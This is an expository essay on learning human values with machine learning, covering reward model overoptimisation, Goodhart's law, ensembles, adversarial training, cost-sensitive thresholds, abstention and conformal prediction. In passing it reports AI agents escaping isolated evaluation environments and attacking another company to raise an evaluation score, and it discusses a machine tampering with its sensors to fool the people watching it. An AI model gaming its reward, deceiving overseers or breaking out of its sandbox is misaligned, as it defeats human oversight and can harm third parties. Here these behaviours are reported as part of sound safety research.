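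When several candidates remain, Armstrong suggests a conservative mixture, such as adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one candidate gives a future 9 points and another gives it 1, while both give a second future 5 points. Each future totals 10 points, but the logarithms add up to about 2.2 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so the machine picks the second, which both candidates rate reasonably well. Armstrong points out that few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer they gave would lead to a world that still has both art and people.

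He calls this mixture a placeholder and says it doesn't really work when candidates are directly opposed. If one candidate counts each contented teddy as a gain and the other counts it as a wrong, each new teddy raises one score and lowers the other. The machine might settle on a few teddies, which wouldn't be right under either candidate.

### Staying away from ambiguous situations

Armstrong has also proposed that a machine avoid such cases instead of resolving them, as a default for situations that are both ambiguous and far from anything people know. Nobody needs to settle the ethics of a race of willing slaves if nobody ever creates one. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because a clear gap separates humans from other animals. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, the boundary would be much harder to draw. One option he mentions is not to allow edge cases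 that would undermine the principle.

A factory robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes doesn't need a rule for red eggs if workers remove the odd items first. A few will get past the workers, so the robot needs a way to handle those, but it doesn't need a complete theory of eggs and cubes.

Replying to Armstrong's original post on learning values like image categories, David Manheim saw a conflict between the post's aim of resolving the fuzziness in people's goals and the advice to avoid distant situations where that fuzziness becomes critical. A system that gets better at resolving ambiguity has less reason to avoid it, and a system that always avoids ambiguity never needs to resolve it. Manheim thought designers could partly reconcile the two strategies by pursuing neither fully. They could limit how far the system strays from its initial behaviour and how much it may infer about fuzzy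 goals without an outside check.

That compromise is sensible, but someone has to set both limits. It also depends on noticing the ambiguity in time. Another of Armstrong's readers warned that measures of uncertainty prevent many failures but won't detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong answered that he thinks of detection as a matter of degree.

Avoidance is also less useful for very capable systems, because side effects are hard to avoid. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent system that starts an ordinary company and can predict that one employee will spend his salary on making the teddies. The system could refuse to hire him, but that would have drawbacks, and to decide whether to accept them it would need a view about the teddies. The problem is worse when a system searches for unusual situations because they score well.

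### What people have to supply

With this method, people don't have to label every case, but they still need to give a clear answer on the cases that separate the candidates. Choosing those cases well reduces the work. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had robots that were learning a task from people ask about the features the teaching had covered poorly. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing questions. In a study with real users, explaining which features each question was about helped further. These users presumably knew how they wanted the task done and had only failed to convey it.

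More feedback can fill that kind of gap, but it can't remove the fuzziness of an underdefined preference. Armstrong says a system must resolve that ambiguity some other way, and he describes asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks it is harder to get the right extension onto the list of candidates than to choose it from the list, which agrees with what Benoit and colleagues found for images.

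People may be unable to help with the list either. The digit classifiers used mixed images to learn which features can vary independently, and engineers could make as many of those images as they liked. For the teddies, they would need a varied collection of semi-sentient beings, or at least realistic descriptions of them, and whoever wrote the descriptions would be guessing which features matter. Even if they managed this and asked a thousand people whether making the teddies was wrong, people might mostly say no if they had just read about pets and yes if they had just read about servants. The learner could train on these answers as easily as on a thousand labeled photos of white cats.

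## What happens when a learned score is maximised

A dog classifier in a photo app labels whatever pictures people take. If it mistakes one mop in a thousand for a dog, users will see that mistake about once in every thousand pictures of mops. With a reward model, engineers instead generate many possible replies and keep the one with the highest score, or train a policy until most of its replies score highly. In both cases, the replies that the reward model badly overrates are the most likely to reach a user, so an error that is rare in testing can be common in use.

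Unfamiliar cases sometimes arise by chance, as white cats did for the network trained on black ones. Maximising a learned score also selects for them, because the highest scores often belong to cases the model has misjudged.

### A score that ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly

Suppose a system chooses among candidate plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of values between −1 and 1. Its learned score equals the true value, except that one candidate in 1,000, at random, has its score raised by 100. The score misorders two candidates only when exactly one is corrupted and that one is worse, which happens in about one pair in 1,000. The score would therefore be about 99.9% accurate on the usual pairwise test of a reward model.

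Now the system scores 1,000 candidates and picks the best. The chance that at least one of them is corrupted is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Any corrupted candidate beats every uncorrupted one, so a corrupted candidate wins 63% of the time. Corruption changes only the score, so the average true value of corrupted candidates is zero, the same as for the rest. When several are corrupted, the one with the highest true value wins, which raises the average for corrupted winners to about 0.28. The best of the 1,000 candidates has a true value of about 3.2 on average.

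| Candidates scored | Chance that the winner is corrupted | Average true value of the winner | Average with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same score, and only the size of the search changes. Widening the search improves the result at first, then worsens it. With 10,000 candidates the average recovers to 1.5, because about ten corrupted candidates now compete with each other, but an error-free score would give 3.9. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would only delay the fall until the search was about ten times as wide.

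Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to what a search will find. Suppose a second score equals the true value plus random noise with half the spread of the true values. It ranks only 85% of pairs correctly, yet the candidate it scores highest out of 1,000 has an average true value of 2.9, about twice what the 99.9% score achieves. The noisy score does better because its many mistakes are small, mostly between candidates of similar value, whereas the more accurate score makes a few very large ones.

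Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once someone optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but if the marks matter enough, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) opens with a more recent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their isolated environments and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of a high score on an evaluation that was meant to measure what they could do.

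### The argument about faces

How much this matters for values depends on what a system does with the values it has learned. A 2022 dispute about whether computers' success with faces is good news centred on that question.

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If designers left out one part of it, such as the dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Almost all the portraits she saw on This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, looked normal, though one showed a face made of neon green goo.

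Grace compared an adult who writes down human values from memory and leaves out boredom to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. A network that learned values from many examples would make much smaller errors, and she couldn't think of a slight error in values that would be a catastrophe. People's values already differ, so a machine whose values were a little off might be no worse than a stranger. If an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned faces, she thought it might well carry them out better than she does.

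Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not persuaded. He would take notice when the image that a system rated most face-like of all looked human. The website's portraits came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The portraits were samples from the generator. Nobody had searched all possible images for the one with the highest "face" score, and people on both sides of the discussion expected such a search to produce something grotesque.

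Grace's defenders answered that a generator doesn't need to maximise anything. One of them set the random inputs of such a network to their most probable values and got an ordinary face. Diffusion models, which were replacing the older networks, also draw samples from the range of images they have learned, and a classifier only steers them towards the request. A planning system could perhaps do the same, drawing from the range of realistic plans and using its model of human values to steer towards the good ones.

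This is a good reply as long as typical results are good enough. But someone who wants an exceptionally good essay doesn't want the most probable one, and people will want AI to find cures and inventions that are not typical. To get those, they would have to steer harder. A defender of the planning idea reported that steering such planners harder produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

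Grace is thinking of a model that produces things like the examples it learned from, and generated faces are strong evidence that this works, even for concepts nobody can define. They are almost no evidence about the case Soares has in mind, where a powerful system maximises a learned score. The diffusion planner lies in between, and its safety depends on how strongly the score steers it. Faces are also limited as evidence because anyone can see at a glance whether a generated face has gone wrong, whereas a plan can look good to everyone who checks it and still be bad.

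### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

Grace's question about slight errors has a fairly exact answer, which Jenner and Treutlein (2022) give in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of a state of the world $s$, and $U'(s)$ the learned value. If they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, maximising $U'$ is nearly as good as maximising $U$. Call the state with the highest learned value $s'$ and the one with the highest true value $s^*$. Then

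$$U(s') \;\geq\; U'(s') - \varepsilon \;\geq\; U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so the machine loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. Grace is right about errors of this kind.

Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error. A learned value function may be almost perfect in ordinary, easily understood situations and completely wrong in a few others. Their example is a machine that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. A reward model trained on people's approval could give this a very high score. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, the average error is only 0.1, but the largest is 100. The guarantee above depends on the largest error, so it would allow a loss of 200 points.

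They add that even a model that perfectly predicted people's answers to every comparison wouldn't be safe to maximise, because people can be fooled about which outcome is better. In the candidate example, by contrast, the error was in the model, and a careful person could have caught it. People's fallibility also explains why they don't think a shortage of training examples is the main difficulty. More examples would teach the model to predict people's answers more exactly, including the answers people give when they are fooled.

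How often real errors are of the dangerous kind is an empirical question, and neither side of this dispute had measured it.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimisation, which means continuing to raise a learned score after the true value has started to fall. Observing this requires knowing the true value of every reply, which is impossible with real human preferences, so they used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human judgements. They trained a reward model on data from the gold standard, optimised a language model against that reward model, and checked the results against the gold standard.

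According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary of the results, the true score rose at first and then fell, as in the table above. The fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data. This is encouraging, since both have grown a great deal since 2022, but it doesn't show that the fall disappears. Also, a computer program used as the gold standard can't reproduce everything that makes human judgement unreliable.

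Karwowski and colleagues tested how general the effect is outside language models. They built thousands of small reinforcement-learning problems, including grids to cross, cliffs to avoid and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each problem, they picked a true reward function at random and made progressively worse proxies by blending it with a second random function. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

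The effect is common but far from universal. Drops were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when the system looked only a short way ahead. The figure can't be applied to chatbots, because their reward models aren't made by mixing in a random function, and training errors might be more or less harmful than random ones.

### Why the true reward turns round

Their explanation for the fall is geometric. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Write these frequencies as $\eta^\pi(s,a)$. The policy's expected total reward is then a simple weighted sum:

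$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The possible sets of frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. Optimising a proxy means moving through the shape in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward also rises until the policy reaches a side of the shape. The policy then has to move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

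In a simplified example, a hotel's cleaning robot spends a share $x$ of its shift on dirt that guests can see and a share $y$ on dirt behind the furniture, where $x + y$ can't exceed 1. The value to the hotel is $0.5x + y$, because the hidden dirt attracts mice. The robot's score is $x + 0.2y$, because most of the feedback comes from guests.

| | Visible dirt | Hidden dirt | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
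| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Shift is full | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Score is at its maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

While the robot has spare time, it raises its score by cleaning more of both the visible and the hidden dirt, and the hotel benefits. Once its shift is full, it can only raise its score by moving time from the hidden dirt to the visible dirt. If the hidden dirt had really mattered less, this change would have helped the hotel too.

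The same picture suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that its direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. Then a step is certain to raise the true reward as long as

$$\text{angle between the step and the proxy} \;+\; \theta \;<\; 90^\circ$$

In the robot's case the two directions are about 52 degrees apart. The first stretch follows the proxy exactly, so the sum is 52 degrees and the robot can go ahead. The slide along the edge is at 56 degrees to the proxy, so the sum rises to 108 degrees and the robot should stop at 0.65. Karwowski and colleagues develop an early-stopping method for the general case and prove that it avoids the fall. They also prove that the angle between the path and the proxy only grows, so once the condition fails, it won't hold again later.

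The method's weak point is the choice of the angle $\theta$. If the angle is too small, the method stops too late, and if it is too large, the method may stop before achieving much. To choose it, the designers need some idea of how wrong the reward model can be, which is close to what they were trying to find out.

Designers also cannot expect to find a proxy that needs no such care. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that nobody can construct a non-trivial proxy guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment or true reward function.

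### Staying close to a reference policy

Chatbot developers already use the Kullback-Leibler penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward model has seen replies like the reference policy's and judges them fairly well, so it makes sense to stay near them. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

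It takes the reference policy's probability for each reply $y$ and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score $r(y)$.

This works well against moderate errors. In the earlier example of candidate plans, if corruption adds 3 points instead of 100, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy's average true value rises from 0 to 1, and it picks a corrupted candidate only 2% of the time.

The penalty works badly when the errors are 100 points. Even with a much stronger penalty, $\beta = 10$, the error multiplies a corrupted candidate's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while one extra point of true value raises a candidate's probability by only about 10%. The policy ends up choosing corrupted candidates 96% of the time, and its average true value is 0.1. The penalty limits its divergence from the reference policy to about 6.4, but nearly all of that movement is towards the errors. With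 an error-free score, a policy could have reached an average true value of 3.6 at the same divergence.

A strong penalty also removes much of the benefit of searching. It suits a chatbot that only has to write somewhat better replies than before, but is less suitable for a system looking for a new treatment, because the plans worth finding may be ones the reference policy would almost never propose.

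### Goodhart's law as overfitting

A form of Goodhart's law is already familiar in machine learning. Training minimises the error rate on the training photos, but that rate stops tracking the true risk when a network starts to memorise, as the one trained on random labels did. Engineers therefore routinely stop training when accuracy on held-out photos begins to fall.

Engineers can run the corresponding check on a reward model by keeping some judgements, or a whole second reward model, out of the optimisation. They then train the policy on the first model's score and watch the second. If both rise, the policy is probably improving. If the first keeps rising while the second falls, they should stop training. They need to check the replies the policy now produces, because a fixed set of old replies contains few of the cases that the search has found. In the candidate example, 1,000 held-out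 candidates would contain no corrupted one 37% of the time, whereas checking the winning candidates would reveal the problem after two or three searches.

Checking policies with a held-out second model is probably the easiest of the remedies, and it doesn't require knowing $\theta$. It has two weaknesses that matter more for values than for photos. The first is that the second model becomes a less independent check the more it is used to choose between policies. If a team trains hundreds of policies and releases the one that the second model scores highest, it has started to optimise that model's score too. Image researchers run the same risk when they keep choosing networks by their results on one test set, but they can collect and label more photographs.

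The other weakness is that the two judges may make the same mistakes. Ordinary overfitting comes from chance features of a particular sample, so a fresh sample exposes it. But if people in general prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a fresh group of people will too, and both scores will rise while the replies get worse. In image classification, someone can usually catch a shared mistake by going back to check what was photographed.

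### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer and will often differ where they don't, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. A system can then lower the score of any reply on which the models disagree.

Judging each candidate by the lowest score from an ensemble of models removes the errors that the models don't share. If each of five models were independently fooled by one candidate in 1,000, this method would be almost perfectly safe, because a candidate would have to fool all five. But if half of the candidates that fooled any one model also fooled the other four, a search through 1,000 candidates would still pick one that fooled all five about 39% of the time.

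Real ensembles seem to fall between these extremes. Formenti and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that penalised uncertain rewards while training language models. Thomas Coste and others found that ensembles helped against overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and others concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Formenti and colleagues give more detailed figures on what disagreement can and can't detect. They trained five preference models, which each estimate the probability that one reply to a prompt is better than another. All five started from the same small language model, with 1.5 billion weights, and each learned from about 10,000 comparisons on prompts that the others didn't see. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, served as the "oracle" and provided the labels in place of people.

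They measured disagreement by the variance of the five models' predictions. If the models predict a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% chance that a reply is the better one, the variance is 0.02, which would put that comparison roughly in the tenth of their data with the most disagreement. On 37,614 new comparisons, the average of the five models agreed with the oracle 75.7% of the time, slightly more often than the best single model, at 75.2%.

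| Comparisons | Share on which the ensemble was wrong |
|---|---|
| The tenth with the least disagreement | 8.0% |
| All | 24.3% |
| The tenth with the most disagreement | 40.6% |

Disagreement between the models is informative, since the most disputed comparisons were wrong five times as often as the least disputed. But the most disputed tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors, and in the tenth where the models agreed most, they were all wrong together about 300 times. A system that relied on agreement would have accepted those answers. A randomly chosen error has higher variance than a randomly chosen correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

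The experiment can't detect errors in the labels themselves. If the oracle preferred long replies regardless of quality, all five models would tend to learn the same preference, they would agree with each other, and the oracle would mark them correct. Formenti and colleagues say that they measure errors against the oracle rather than human judgement.

### Searching for errors in order to correct them

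The same search that exploits a reward model's errors can also help find them. In the candidate example, someone who checked 1,000 candidates at random would find one corrupted candidate on average. Someone who ran 1,000 searches and checked the winner of each would find about 630. Adversarial training adds such cases to the training data with the correct labels, so that the next version of the model doesn't repeat the mistakes. In 2025 Alexander Bukharin and others did something like this in a system called Adv-RM. They trained a language model to write replies that one reward model scored highly but another scored lower.

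Formenti and colleagues turn the search into a game between two language models. Given a prompt $x$, the Leader writes a reply $y$. The Follower sees it and writes another reply, $y'$. The Follower's aim is to make the five preference models disagree about which reply is better, and the Leader's aim is to write replies for which this is difficult:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{Var}(x, y, y')\,]$$

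Here $\pi$ is the Leader's policy and $\omega$ is the Follower's. Both are also trained with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which helps keep their replies readable. If the Leader never changed, the Follower might learn tricks that worked only against that Leader. In a separate comparison, a Follower trained against a changing Leader did better on a standard instruction-following test.

Variance was safer to maximise than a simpler measure of doubt, how close the ensemble's average prediction is to 50%. The simpler measure was better at picking out errors in the existing data. Among the tenth of comparisons that it rated most doubtful, 47.5% were wrong, compared with 40.6% for variance. But a Follower could get a perfect score on it without finding any errors by copying the Leader's reply, since every model gives two identical replies an even chance. Copying gives a variance of zero, because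 all the models make the same prediction.

After 500 training steps, the researchers gave the two models 2,500 new prompts and compared them with the versions they had started from. They flagged any pair of replies that was as disputed as the top tenth of the untrained models' pairs. The trained models' pairs passed this mark 33.7% of the time. The oracle then judged 1,600 pairs from each side, 11 times per pair:

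| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the ensemble was wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, counting only clear preferences | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Ensemble was wrong, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The paper's main evidence for the method is that the game roughly doubled the yield of flagged errors, and nearly tripled it for errors where the oracle's preference was clear. A preference counted as clear if the oracle chose the same reply more than 80% of the time.

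The last row makes the result look less impressive. Of the trained models' flagged pairs, 29.7% were errors, so a team paying the oracle per judgement would have found more errors by sending it random pairs from the untrained models. Many of those errors may have been near-ties that hardly matter, but the researchers don't report how many. Errors found per judgement would be the more useful figure for human annotators, whose time costs far more than the computer's. The game also missed about half of the trained models' errors.

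The Leader offers some evidence about how a preference model's accuracy relates to the quality of the policy trained on it. It was rewarded only for avoiding disagreement, never for writing replies that the ensemble preferred. The oracle still preferred its replies 54.9% of the time over those of a policy trained by Nash learning from human feedback, an established method that does reward a policy for being preferred. Against a newer method based on a similar two-player game, the oracle preferred the Leader's replies 50.7% of the time, which is roughly even. So at this scale, with an evaluator that is right three times in four, avoiding disputed replies worked about as well as pursuing preferred ones. We would expect a result like this if much of a policy's gain from maximising such a score came from the score's mistakes, but a single experiment with small models can't establish that.

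Adversarial training also needs someone who can correctly label the cases the search finds. This is rarely a problem with pictures, because a person can see that an image that fooled a dog classifier isn't a dog. But a reply that fooled five preference models may fool the annotator too, particularly if it is a long technical plan. Formenti and colleagues avoided this problem by using an oracle whose answers were correct by definition. They did not retrain the ensemble on the errors they found, and they say it is not yet known whether doing so would make it more robust.

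## Unequal and unknown costs of error

The formula for true risk weights every wrong label equally, but some errors are worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of cancer screening, where missing a malignant tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. Image classification therefore has this problem too, and engineers have a standard way to handle it if someone can specify how bad each kind of error is.

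### From costs to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, separates estimating probabilities from deciding what to do. The classifier estimates how likely each category is, and the system then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a machine has to permit or block a proposed act that is acceptable with probability $p$. Correct decisions cost nothing, wrongly permitting costs $C_P$ and wrongly blocking costs $C_B$. Permitting is at least as good as blocking when

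$$(1-p)\,C_P \;\leq\; p\,C_B \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \;\geq\; \frac{C_P}{C_P + C_B}$$

If wrongly permitting an act is as bad as wrongly blocking it, the machine should permit the act when it is more than 50% likely to be acceptable. If wrongly permitting is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The machine would then block an act that was 99% likely to be acceptable, because the expected loss is 10 from permitting it and 0.99 from blocking it, counting one wrongful block as a loss of 1. By the same formula, if a missed tumour is 100 times as bad as a needless scan, a screening clinic should recall anyone whose chance of having a tumour is above about 1%.

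The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank \$20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth \$20. Approving a purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount if the purchase is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should then refuse a \$10 purchase when the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a \$1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. Tuning a classifier's threshold to such costs is routine enough that scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes a tool for it.

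The rule needs accurate probabilities, especially near 100%. If a model assigns a probability of 99.95% to acts that are acceptable only 99% of the time, the machine permits them even though the expected cost of permitting them is about ten times that of blocking them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and found that the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was below 10 percentage points. That may be accurate enough for many purposes, but a threshold of 99.9% is only 0.1 percentage points below certainty.

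### Costs that are themselves values

A bank can look up the size of a purchase to work out the cost of an error. When nobody knows the costs in advance, it may still be possible to estimate them from data along with the probabilities, as Elkan and his colleague Zadrozny proposed in work announced in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). A chatbot, however, might reveal a patient's secret or withhold it from a relative who needed to know. How much worse the first error is than the second is another of the values the machine is supposed to be learning, and people will disagree about it as they do about the others. Their choices are also a poor source for it, since votes don't record how much people care.

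Averaging over the possible answers doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the designers think that wrongly permitting is either 10 or 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking, with equal probability. If they set the cost of wrongly blocking to 1 in both cases, wrongly permitting costs 5,005 on average and the threshold is 99.98%. If they set the cost of wrongly permitting to 1 in both cases, wrongly blocking costs either 0.1 or 0.0001, about 0.05 on average, and the threshold is 95.2%. The thresholds differ only because a different cost is held fixed, and the designers have to decide which one to fix, much as they had to decide whether one student's points were worth the same as another's.

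### Errors that cannot be undone

Adding up expected losses makes sense when later gains can make up for earlier losses. A bank that approves 10,000 purchases at 99.9% confidence will lose money on about ten of them and recover it from the rest. But if a machine drains a wetland that holds a species' last population, no number of good decisions afterwards will bring the species back. When an error could be permanent, the designers need to know the chance of at least one error. At 99.9% confidence per act, that chance is 63% after 1,000 acts and 95% after 3,000.

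Permanent errors also undermine the usual way of improving a learner, which is to let it make mistakes and then correct them. They make waiting valuable too, because the machine can still drain the wetland next year if people decide they want it drained. A formula with only two options, permitting an action or blocking it permanently, leaves out the value of waiting.

### Rare disasters and average accuracy

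Suppose one model causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions and is otherwise perfect, while another makes a trivial error once in 100. The first is 99.99% accurate and the second 99%. But if a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as a trivial error, the more accurate model does 100 times as much damage.

Training for accuracy can even produce a classifier that never predicts a rare category. Elkan reports that when one category was common and all the others were rare, C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, often reduced its tree to a single rule that put every example in the common category. He calls such a classifier "useless" if missing a rare case is a serious error.

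Testing for rare errors takes many examples. Suppose the testers want to show that a machine's error rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the machine would get through $n$ independent trials without an error with probability $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5%:

$$0.999^n \leq 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

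So they need about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error turns up, they need about 4,740 trials in all. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free trials.

Three thousand independent moral decisions are harder to find than three thousand photographs, because a machine tends to get many versions of the same dilemma all right or all wrong. The answers used to mark the machine must also be more reliable than the machine itself. Participants in the kidney study were inconsistent enough that, if testers marked a machine against single responses, it would appear to fail dozens of times per 1,000 trials even if it always gave the participants' usual answer.

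### Asking when unsure

Abstention gives the machine a third action. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the basic rule, often called the reject option, to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that it is optimal to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the costs. Suppose that asking a person costs a fifth as much as wrongly blocking an act, and that the person always answers correctly. With the earlier ratio of 1,000 to 1, the expected costs are:

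| Probability that the act is acceptable | Permit | Block | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| 99.99% | 0.10 | 0.9999 | 0.20 |

The machine should block an act if the probability that it is acceptable is below 20%, permit it if the probability is above 99.98%, and ask about everything in between. That is reasonable if few cases fall in between, but a machine that rarely reaches 99.98% confidence will ask about nearly every act it doesn't block.

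Designers can't get this behaviour from a language model just by telling it the costs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which models abstained about equally often whatever penalty for errors the prompt stated. They did better when the experimenters applied the threshold afterwards to the confidence the models reported. Elkan recommended separating estimation from decision in this way, but models also tend to overstate their confidence.

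### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A model can be confident and wrong about inputs unlike any it was trained on, so designers also look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured a reward model's accuracy on such inputs, using a second model's judgments as the correct answers. The reward model picked the better reply 75.9% of the time when the replies contained only steps supported by its training data, but 58.1% of the time, not far above guessing, when they contained unsupported steps. The share of replies with unsupported steps grew as the policy was optimised.

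One detector trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical replies. Its predictions are poor on replies of a kind it hasn't seen, so a large prediction error is a warning. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the system lowers the scores of such replies before choosing the best of several. (Disagreement within an ensemble is another warning sign, which *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses.)

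Distance from the training data and disagreement among reward models can give conflicting signals. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with different amounts of caution. The more cautious policies produced replies closer to the reward model's training data, but disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was higher on those replies. A detector based on distance alone would have rated them the safest.

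Detectors can also be too narrow. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied cases in which an irrelevant addition, such as a tag on the better reply saying that its quality is low, changes a reward model's preference. Detectors that read the model's raw internal activity performed close to chance on kinds of addition that had not been used to set them up. Detectors that first used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into separate features did much better.

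Even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, people would still have to decide what to do next. A car in a new colour is unfamiliar but harmless, and a request for a stranger's address may be harmful even though it looks ordinary.

### A guarantee from counting

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others pioneered in the 1990s, checks a model's confidence against labelled cases kept out of its training. It works with any model, however bad, though a bad model gets less useful answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, describe a version for preferences:

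1. Train a model on some of the comparisons and keep $n$ others for calibration.
2. Give each calibration comparison a surprise score, $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate $\gamma$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\gamma) \rceil$ as the cut-off.
4. For a new comparison, list every answer whose surprise score is no higher than the cut-off.

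With 99 calibration comparisons and a failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. Suppose it is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 30%. If the model gives reply $A$ an 80% chance of being preferred and reply $B$ 20%, the list contains only $A$. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the list contains both, and the system can hand the case to a person, as *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) proposes. The guarantee is that

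$$P(\text{the person's choice is on the list}) \;\geq\; 1-\gamma$$

The proof is that if the new comparison comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds only on average over all comparisons. If 5% of them are dangerous, a 90% guarantee can hold even when the right answer is missing from every dangerous one. Listing both answers, which amounts to abstaining, also counts as a success. If the system abstains on 80% of comparisons and the right answer is missing from 10% of all lists, half of its decisions are wrong. A stricter target also needs more data. With a tolerated failure rate of one in 1,000, the method always lists both answers if it has fewer than 999 calibration comparisons.

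### Tests on preference models

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) controls the error rate among the decisions that a system actually makes. The system uses a language model to judge which of two replies people would prefer. Because such judges often favour whichever reply comes first, the system runs the model on each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. It accepts the verdict if the average is far enough from 50%.

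To set that limit, they require the accepted calibration cases to satisfy

$$\text{errors} \;-\; \alpha \times \text{accepted cases} \;\leq\; -1$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. At a target of 10%, ten accepted cases with no errors are enough, or twenty with one error. At a target of one in 1,000, the system needs at least 1,000 accepted cases without an error.

The method met its targets on three sets of human comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, judges that had to decide every case were wrong between 22% and 27% of the time. With abstention, they decided the following shares:

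| Target error rate | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably decide more comparisons. The larger model decided 93.5% of comparisons at the 10% target on RewardBench, so the share a model can decide depends heavily on how clear the cases are. But even a 5% error rate is fifty times the 0.1% that a 99.9% threshold allows. Badshah and colleagues also removed every comparison that people had called a tie, and a machine deciding about values can't remove the cases on which people are evenly divided.

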